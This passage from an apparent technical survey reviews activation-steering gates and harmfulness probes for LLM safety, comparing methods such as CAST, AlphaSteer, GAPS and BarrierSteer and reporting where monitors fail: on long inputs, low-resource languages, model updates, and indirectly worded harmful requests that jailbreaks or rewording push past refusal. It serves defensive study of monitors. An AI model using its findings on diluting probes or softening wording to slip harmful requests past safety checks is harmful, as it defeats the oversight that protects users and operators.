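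The same caution applies to harmless prompts. With AlphaSteer, the share of XSTest's safe questions that the models answered fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, and accuracy on mathematics barely changed. With CAST, all three models scored zero in mathematics, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to conditions that misclassify the problems as malicious prompts. But when Luo and colleagues ran CAST on three other models, accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed at 89.0% on Phi4-mini, fell from 91.3% to 87.0% on Qwen3-8B, and collapsed only on Gemma3-4B, from 84.7% to 24.7%. Their own on/off gate, which reads a different part of each layer, changed accuracy by no more than half a point on any of the three models. CAST's failure on mathematics therefore reflects its detector and settings more than gates in general.

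### Steering part of an activation

A push can also do less damage by changing fewer numbers. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep a gate or graded strength g for deciding when to steer, and add two tests for each neuron, by which they mean one entry in the activation:

h'_d = h_d + α · g · m_d · q_d · v_d

Here d is the position of the entry, and m_d and q_d are each 0 or 1. The method fixes m_d in advance, setting it to 1 only if the entry alone separates examples of the unwanted concept from other examples with an AUROC more than seven standard errors from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

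GAPS computes q_d afresh for each token. It fits one normal curve to the entry's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on desired ones. If the heights of these curves at the current value are f_u and f_d, then

q_d = 1 if f_u / (f_u + f_d) > 1/2, and q_d = 0 otherwise

The method leaves an entry unchanged if it already looks normal for desired text. It replaces a single threshold with thousands, one for each entry. The cut-off of one half assumes that unwanted and desired text are equally common, which is far from true of most traffic.

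Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on toxic text and on avoiding named concepts, not on refusing harmful requests. Gemma-3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.5% of the time without steering, 3.7% with CAST and 2.1% with GAPS added to CAST. Scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, were almost the same with and without GAPS. On Qwen-3 1.7B, adding GAPS to CAST lowered the toxic rate from 3.6% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from the test that GAPS repeats for each token. These results suggest that a gate's side effects depend partly on how crude the intervention is, and that a designer can reduce them without moving the threshold.

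Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, take the correction from the shape of a learned boundary. They train a neural network b(h) to be at least zero on activations from safe responses and below a negative margin −ε on those from unsafe ones. During generation, their method, BarrierSteer, leaves the activation alone while b(h) ≥ δ, and they set δ to zero. If b(h) falls below δ, the method looks for the step u closest to the model's own step, h_t − h_{t−1}, that satisfies

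∇b(h_t) · u + α(b(h_t) − δ) ≥ 0

and replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. The gradient ∇b points toward safer activations, so the condition requires the step to head toward safety at a rate of at least α times the shortfall. With one boundary the answer is a simple formula:

h'_t = h_t + c · ∇b / |∇b|²

c = max(0, α(δ − b) − ∇b · (h_t − h_{t−1}))

BarrierSteer is therefore a gate with threshold δ, followed by a correction that adapts in size and direction. Tran and colleagues tested it on four model families against ten attacks. They report much lower attack success, preserved scores on MMLU and mathematics, and none of the excess refusals that fixed-direction steering caused. BarrierSteer computed its corrections 58 to 79 times as fast as the closest earlier method. They acknowledge that a larger α corrects unsafe activations more aggressively but can reduce performance. The mathematical guarantees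 hold only if the learned boundary matches real harm. The training labels are rough, because every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even in a harmless opening.

### What outside comparisons found

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AdaSteer, AlphaSteer, CAST and always-on steering on the same prompts. They began with 50 harmful prompts that each of four models had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbors, half of which kept the structure of the original and half of which reused its alarming words. They tuned every method on separate validation data. The table shows each method's results averaged over the four models.

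| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors not refused | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Always on | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

AlphaSteer refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless neighbors than CAST on all four models. AdaSteer did the same on three, but on Llama it refused more of both. The graded methods therefore generally did better than CAST's gate near the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

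On exam questions, which look nothing like an attack, the order reversed. CAST reduced accuracy the least on three of the four models, while AlphaSteer reduced it by more than 10 points on two of them despite its design. If wrongly refusing a harmless neighbor is as bad as getting an exam question wrong, AlphaSteer does less damage than CAST only when more than about 38% of harmless traffic resembles the neighbors, a far higher share than most services would receive. This comparison leaves out AlphaSteer's refusal rate on harmful prompts, which was 7 points higher than CAST's. Canesse and colleagues also tested each method at only one setting, so a CAST gate with a lower threshold might have made up some of that difference.

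The experiments with on/off gates lacked a comparison at equal side effects. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, provide one for toxic text. Their method, DSAS, uses a probe's probability p at each token to mix the original activation with a steered one:

h' = (1 − p) · h + p · (steered h)

The table gives the percentage of toxic completions. Each method uses the strongest setting that kept MMLU accuracy within 3% of the original and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%.

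| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of averages, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Scaling the steering strength with the probe's output worked better than always-on steering with the same vector on all three models. Neither CAST nor AlphaSteer was consistently better than the other, and on Gemma always-on steering beat both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the methods also use different detectors and vectors. A test that kept the probe and steering vector fixed and replaced only the threshold with a graded response would show that effect more clearly.

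### The case for a gate

When a gate doesn't fire, h' equals h exactly, and with the same random choices the model produces the same answer as without the gate. So the share of harmless requests that steering can affect is at most the false positive rate. A designer can measure that rate from scores alone and limit it with conformal calibration, whatever the steering does afterward. A method that moves every activation slightly has no such limit, so its designer has to generate and judge answers on each kind of task, and a small loss in an untested task can go unnoticed.

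An accurate gate also allows stronger steering. Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength from 0 to 3 on Qwen3-8B, and performance on harmless tasks stayed nearly flat because the gate seldom fired on those tasks. A strength of 0.5 was enough against one kind of jailbreak, while another needed at least 1. The designer could therefore choose a strength for the harder attack with little effect on ordinary requests, although the few harmless requests that trigger the gate are steered at full strength.

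Gates are also easier to audit. An operator can log each score and threshold, then review every request on which the gate fired. DSAS and AlphaSteer also produce numbers that an operator could log, but because they act on every request, the operator would still have to decide how large an intervention needs review.

A designer can combine the two approaches by using a gate to decide whether to intervene and a graded or selective correction when the gate fires. BarrierSteer works this way, and so does GAPS when CAST supplies its gate. The combination leaves unflagged requests unchanged and can reduce the damage from false firings, but harmful requests that the gate misses still go uncorrected.

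## Tests on inputs unlike the calibration data

Most of the steering experiments above used test prompts similar to the calibration prompts. Users of a real service write about other subjects, in other languages and sometimes at far greater length. Such requests are not exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantees described earlier no longer apply. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on harmless requests from a new source.

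### Shifted scores and lost separation

New inputs can shift all the scores up or down by the same amount, or bring the harmful and harmless scores closer together. The table compares these cases for two normal distributions with equal variance. Their means start three standard deviations apart, and the threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Change in the scores | False positives, old threshold | Misses, old threshold | Misses after resetting to 1% false positives | AUROC |
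|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 25% | 0.98 |
| All fall by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 63% | 25% | 0.98 |
| All rise by one standard deviation | 9% | 5% | 25% | 0.98 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by two standard deviations | 1% | 91% | 91% | 0.76 |

Recalibrating the threshold fully corrects a uniform shift, but it can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless requests, because moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. In the last row, lowering the miss rate back to 25% would mean firing on 37% of harmless requests.

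AUROC depends only on how the scores rank requests, so shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC on new inputs therefore shows that some threshold would work, but the old one may not. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that changes in the inputs degraded thresholds and probability estimates before they degraded ranking.

### New subject matter

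*ALTSTEER* compares gates on subjects that were not used to build them. One was CAST's gate, which CAST's search procedure had set to layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25 on Llama-3.1-8B. This gate fired on many ordinary mathematics problems. The table shows the effect on answers to GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). The last row combines four sets of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages.

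| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with CAST | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 | 1.1 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 31.8 | 1.4 | 47.2 | 3.0 |
| XSTest safe prompts answered | 93.6 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 85.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 93.3 |

These figures imply that the gate fired on nearly every GSM8K problem. The models generated text without randomness, so a problem that didn't trigger the gate should have received the same answer as it would without the gate. For Llama's accuracy to fall from 74.6% to 0.4%, the gate must have fired on at least 99.5% of the problems that Llama would have solved.

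This was hard to predict from XSTest, where CAST reduced the share of safe prompts answered by only 4 to 6 percentage points. A threshold assigns every possible activation to one side or the other, but CAST's search checks only where its own harmful and harmless examples fall. Other kinds of text can land on either side, so a gate can trigger on mathematics problems even though they sound nothing like attacks.

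A rival team ran CAST here, and CAST's developers might have configured it better. CAST avoided the collapse on two of the three models that Luo, Wei and Zhao tested. Graded methods can collapse too, not just on/off gates. In the same comparison, the graded method AdaSteer cut Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 82.9% to 7.4%, while Llama's fell by less than 3 points.

One gate fires when a prompt is closer to the average harmful prompt than to the average harmless one. With averages computed from MaliciousInstruct (100 harmful instructions) and Alpaca, it missed many harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. A harmful request that differs enough from those in MaliciousInstruct can be closer to the harmless average. *ALTSTEER* plots the scores but gives no miss rate, so it is hard to say how serious the failure was.

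Adding mathematics problems to CAST's calibration set might have led the search to a better layer or threshold. That remedy is less promising when harmful and harmless requests share a subject. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic but asked for different actions, such as deploying malware and analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Schwarz built a harmfulness direction for each of five models from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench's harmful prompts.

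The AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model on a broad test set, but it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The old thresholds still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also fired on 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. False firings stayed low on XSTest.

Schwarz then chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the false positive rate and the miss rate was still 23% to 33%. If the two sets of scores followed equally wide normal curves with the same AUROCs, the best threshold would give 22% to 35%, so overlap between the scores is enough to explain the errors. New probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction on the three models where Schwarz tried them. The activations therefore contained the necessary information that a direction learned from obviously different prompts didn't capture.

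### Low-resource languages

Models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

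One possible explanation is that the models don't recognize harm in these languages. To test this, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. Harmful prompts still scored above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores than the same prompts in high-resource languages, so a threshold calibrated on high-resource languages can miss them.

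Their first repair kept the direction and moved only the threshold, to the value with the highest F1 on a few labeled prompts in the target language. With one or two examples of each class, this often improved F1 on new prompts. Using the same examples to compute a new direction usually worked less well, as one would expect if the scores had mainly shifted.

Their full method has four steps.

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language, and describe every activation by its position along the ten main axes of these directions.
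2. Fit a logistic-regression classifier to those ten numbers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language plus 32 of each from the target language.
3. Choose the threshold that maximizes F1 on the target-language examples.
4. During generation, add the high-resource harmfulness direction v if the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise remove whatever part of the activation lies along v, which gives h' = h − (h · v)v when v has length 1.

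When the gate misses a harmful request, the last step can prevent a refusal that the model would have given by itself, as can the two-way steering of Alagharu and colleagues.

The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages. "Old calibration" means the classifier and threshold were based only on examples in high-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: old calibration | Harmful: recalibrated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: old calibration | Harmless: recalibrated |
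|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Aziz and colleagues summarize each result as refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. Compared with no steering, the old calibration raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 on Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 on Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 on Llama. Recalibration raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5. Llama also needed calibration examples from the language being tested. A Gemma classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on another (an average F1 of 0.908, against 0.912 on the same language), while Llama's F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

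Across the three models, the recalibrated method had an average selectivity of 54.5, compared with 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer given the same target-language examples. The unsteered models averaged 34.0, so CAST did not improve on them by this measure. Selectivity weights both refusal rates equally, which is a poor fit for traffic where harm is rare, but the new method's lead doesn't depend on the weighting because it refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either competitor. As with *ALTSTEER*, the team that adapted the competing methods was also promoting its own.

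The absolute gain looks less attractive when harmful requests are rare. Compared with no steering, the recalibrated method refused about 23 percentage points more harmful prompts and 3 points more harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that means roughly 1,200 extra false refusals for each additional harmful request refused. A stricter threshold would need more data, because 32 harmless examples can only support a false positive limit of 3% on average, or about 9% with 95% confidence.

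A stricter threshold would also show how much less clearly the scores separate harmful from harmless requests in these languages. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.85 means catching only about 19% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Recalibration corrects the shift in scores but doesn't reduce the overlap between the two distributions.

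Some of the failures that remained after recalibration were not caused by the threshold. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. On Qwen, it had missed only 32.2% of them, so in most cases the gate fired and the steering failed. In Amharic, an extreme case, Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, yet the model answered most of the flagged prompts.

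Most of the evidence comes from prompts translated with Google Translate, which may differ from what native speakers would write. On IndoSafety, a set of prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited, the classifiers missed only about 5% of harmful prompts. The automatic judge also tended to overcount refusals. Its labels differed from those of human annotators on 45 of 600 answers, and in 32 of those cases only the judge had labeled the answer a refusal.

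### Long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer inputs. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts and conversations for most of them. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mainly of code, with a harmful or harmless request placed before, after or within it.

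They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe, but an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. According to the paper's list of data splits, they set the thresholds using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected how probes compared on the test sets but not where their thresholds were set.

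The false-positive rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, but if one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting implies that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false positive.

The table shows how several probes performed on short and long inputs. All figures are percentages.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
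|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Learned weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Sum of several maxima | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Maximum of ten-token averages | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

The differences on short inputs are modest and don't predict what happens on long ones because of pooling, the step that combines the scores for each token into one score for the whole input.

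Taking the mean dilutes an attack. Suppose that k of an input's n tokens belong to the harmful request and have an average score of a, while the rest have an average score of b. The mean is then

b + (k/n) × (a − b)

Let a be the mean over the harmful tokens and b the mean over the rest. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt raises the overall mean by a tenth of the difference between a and b. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the increase is about one nine-thousandth of that difference. Ordinary variation between codebases easily hides an effect this small. A learned weighted average gives suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh them.

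Taking the maximum avoids dilution but gives the probe more chances to fire by mistake. If q is the chance that a harmless token scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, then

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in 1.5 million, the false positive rate is 0.07% for a 1,000-token prompt and 45% for a 900,000-token one. Real token scores aren't independent, but the example shows how a threshold that looks strict on short prompts can flag 44% of long ones. This probe was trained with a weighted average and used maxima only afterwards, which may have made the problem worse. But another probe that was trained with maxima still flagged 82.1% of long harmless inputs.

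Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd token, while a harmful passage can still fill a whole window. Training on long inputs instead of short ones gave similar error rates but cost 22 times as much.

A higher threshold for long inputs might have helped the probe that sums maxima, since it missed no long attacks at its old threshold. Recalibrating the mean looks hopeless, because pooling has almost erased the difference that a threshold would need. The token scores still contained the information, however. The running average in the table uses a linear probe trained in the same way, and it missed only 1.7% of long attacks. Restoring the separation therefore required combining the scores differently, but no new information from the model.

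The weights made a large difference even for the selected design. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. With the higher weight, the probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, down from 10.0%, but flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, up from 0.4%. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because they also used the weights to choose which of 100 trained copies of each probe to keep.

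### Conversations and adversarial prompts

In a conversation, harmful intent may become clear only after several turns. On synthetic conversations that escalated toward a cyberattack, the selected Gemini probe missed 26.3% of attacks and flagged 11.5% of harmless security discussions. The probe that summed maxima missed 2.7% of these attacks but flagged 70.5% of the harmless discussions. The training data included just 41 conversational attacks, so more examples might improve both rates.

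*ALTSTEER* ran a milder test, placing a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer before each of 200 harmful prompts. The gate fired on 89.5% of the harmful prompts, down from 93.0% when they stood alone, a difference of only seven prompts. None of the conversations escalated gradually.

The selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks in one set of adversarial prompts and 42.5% in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 8.7% and 20.7%, respectively. Since neither was better on both sets, combining them could help. When Kramár and colleagues sent the inputs with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either classifier alone. The margins of error were wide.

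### When the model changes

Updating a model changes its activations, so the distribution of a gate's inputs can shift even if users keep sending the same prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that released updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while barely affecting AUROC. Checking only AUROC after an update therefore missed most of the failures.

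A much better check was to run a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and measure the false positive rate at the existing threshold. This caught most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the data also caught most of them, but it flagged about half of the updates that did no damage. Resetting the threshold using stored or newly collected harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target.

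An operator who recalibrates on live traffic doesn't know what share of the requests are harmful. If that share rises, a threshold set at a fixed percentile of all scores rises too, and attackers could cause this deliberately. Calibrating on a set of harmless prompts avoids this problem, but the operator also needs labeled harmful prompts to detect whether harmful requests now score lower.

The threshold also needs to be recalibrated when the gate's own model is replaced. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that offers hints during conversations. They found that the threshold for a 2% false alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across six gate models.

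## Studies of what the harmfulness signal measures

Resetting a threshold helps only if the score still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, which depends on what the score measures. It could measure how harmful a request is, how inclined the model is to refuse it, or how closely its wording resembles that of typical harmful requests. These three are usually correlated, so a gate's error rates on most test sets are similar whichever one the score measures. They differ on harmful requests that the model answers, which are the requests the gate is meant to catch.

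### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the last of the chat-format markers that follow it. When they left out the markers, refusals of harmful AdvBench instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

To find out what each position encodes, they averaged the activations there for harmful instructions that the model refused, and separately for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless ones that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, the answered harmful instructions were closer to the harmless average, and the refused harmless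 ones were closer to the harmful average. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular on Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Jailbreaks that used nonsense suffixes or elaborate prompt templates generally suppressed the refusal signal but could leave the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

The causal evidence is less consistent. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. On Llama 3, refusals reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also repeated the test in which pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of a request. The push flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B, but none on Llama-3.1-8B once it was the same size as a random push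 used for comparison. Zhao and colleagues call their own result, from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, an existence proof.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. At the end of the instruction it computes

s = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

and flags the request if s is above zero. The averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3 on cases that the model itself got wrong or that a persuasive jailbreak got past it. All figures are the percentage classified correctly.

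| Model | Persuasion: Latent Guard | Persuasion: Llama Guard 3 | Answered harmful: Latent Guard | Answered harmful: Llama Guard 3 | Refused harmless: Latent Guard | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 45.5 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 | 6.8 | 59.3 | 37.3 | 78.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0 | 17.8 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 50.0 |

Latent Guard caught more than half of the harmful instructions that each model had answered. It also kept working after an attack that fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The models then accepted harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores barely changed.

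Results on unfamiliar text were much worse. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 version flagged 34.0% of unsafe messages and 19.9% of safe ones. The Llama 2 version flagged 72.7% and 64.7%. If the scores follow equally wide normal curves, these figures correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.62 and 0.56, so moving the threshold away from zero would not have let either version separate unsafe messages from safe ones well.

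"Harmful" covers many kinds of content, which is part of the problem. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. A detector built from a few kinds of harm can therefore miss others. On another test set, adding 50 examples of sexual content raised Qwen2's recall on that category from 21.5% to 94.1%. Recall is measured only on unsafe text, so false firings may also have risen.

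### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, calls these upstream and downstream failures. A gate that reads the harmfulness signal can help with downstream failures, but it is less useful for upstream failures because the signal is weak or absent.

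Aziz and colleagues found many downstream failures in low-resource languages, where harmfulness scores were lower but still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also showed that the signal contributes to refusal. Deleting their harmfulness direction cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. But they read this direction at the prompt's final token, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, so it may mix harmfulness with refusal.

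Other studies find the harmfulness and refusal signals in different layers. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm became readable in the middle layers, along nearly the same direction in every language tested. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers, and its absolute cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes training the model to couple them. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that can skip layers to save computation. In one example, a probe at layer 16 scored a prompt as strongly harmful, but a decision about a later layer determined whether the model refused.

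Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a model's moral understanding affects its refusals. The experiment copied activations between matched requests, but only along a growing number of directions that carry moral content. On OLMo-3, 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap disappeared, with 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. Model families may therefore differ in how much knowledge of harm their refusals leave unused and a gate could use.

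### What a gate on each signal can catch

A gate that reads the refusal signal may not trigger on harmful requests that the model already fails to refuse, as noted earlier for *ALTSTEER*'s gate. It can still catch requests that the model came close to refusing, because its score is graded while the model's decision is all or nothing. But requests that the model has no tendency to refuse will get low scores. A gate that reads harmfulness could catch those requests too, provided its score stays accurate on unfamiliar wording.

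Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both kinds of gate on 15 open models, using 38 ways of turning activations into a score. To find out which signal a score followed, they took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC of A's score as a predictor of A's refusals on those prompts, and π_B is the same for B. If both models produce the same scores, Π is exactly zero, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. If each model's score follows its own refusals, Π is positive. The model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal gave about 0.45 to 0.49.

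Scores from the end of the instruction were largely independent of the model's refusals, which supports Zhao and colleagues' findings. The scores were also fragile, and on reworded prompts Latent Guard ranked prompts by harm less accurately than a simple word-frequency classifier on all 15 models. Trained probes only matched a text classifier trained on the same examples.

Scores from the last marker did better. With as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced, they caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. But the gain was larger for scores that followed the model's refusals more closely. Part of the gain was also an artifact, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and so counted some replies as answers when they had hedged or refused in other words.

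The more independent signal was less accurate, so a designer who wants a check on the model has to choose between independence and accuracy. *False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests one reason for the inaccuracy. Its probes scored above 98% on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, as one would expect if they had learned surface patterns.

### Recall on the requests a model would answer

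Studies usually measure a detector's recall on all harmful requests, including those the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured recall separately on the harmful requests the model would answer.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. Two models, one of which had also done most of the rewriting, checked that every version asked for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 100% of cases.

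The target model, Gemma-4-31B, gave eight responses to each version. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one response provided the requested help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. For 86% of these, two automated graders, judging against the original request, both rated at least one answer harmful.

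Karne then tested four text classifiers, a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) and a version of Latent Guard. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table shows the results on indirect wording. "Let through" is the number of requests, out of 344, that got past the monitor in a wording that Gemma answered. The last column is the correlation between the monitor's misses and the model's answers (ρ in the formula for missed harm), calculated from the two recall figures.

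| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Let through, of 344 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 | 0.49 |
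| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 | 0.42 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The three that read Gemma's activations had the highest correlations, as one would expect if they fail to detect harm in the same requests as Gemma does. The linear probe caught 43% of the indirect requests overall. Gemma answered and the probe missed about 42% of all the indirect requests, compared with about 30% if the probe's misses had been independent of Gemma's answers.

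The answered requests may have been milder than the refused ones, so Karne split the text classifiers' results into eight categories of harm. The classifiers' pooled recall was higher on refused requests in every category. The 344 requests are stronger evidence, because only the wording of each request changes.

The pattern also held for the four text classifiers when Qwen3-32B was the target, although gpt-oss-safeguard's recall on indirect requests was almost equal for the two groups. Karne did not repeat the activation monitor tests on Qwen3-32B.

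### Why a high AUROC hid the gap

AUROC averages over all harmful requests, so good results on refused requests can offset poor results on answered ones. Karne reports the average and confidence interval of Gemma's harmfulness score for each group, which is enough to estimate this effect for Latent Guard. If the scores are normally distributed, Latent Guard's AUROC is about 0.92 on refused indirect requests and 0.76 on answered ones. The average of these two values, weighted by the number of requests, is 0.84, close to the measured 0.83.

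Benchmark wording also hides the gap. Only 14 of the 647 requests were originally indirect, and Gemma answered only 60 of the originals, so recall on such a benchmark mostly reflects requests that the model refuses anyway. When the requests were worded bluntly, the linear probe caught 94% of them, with an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding.

### Looser thresholds and stacked monitors

Lowering the threshold does catch more of the requests that matter, at a steep price. This is how the three activation monitors did on the 344 requests as Karne loosened the false positive limit:

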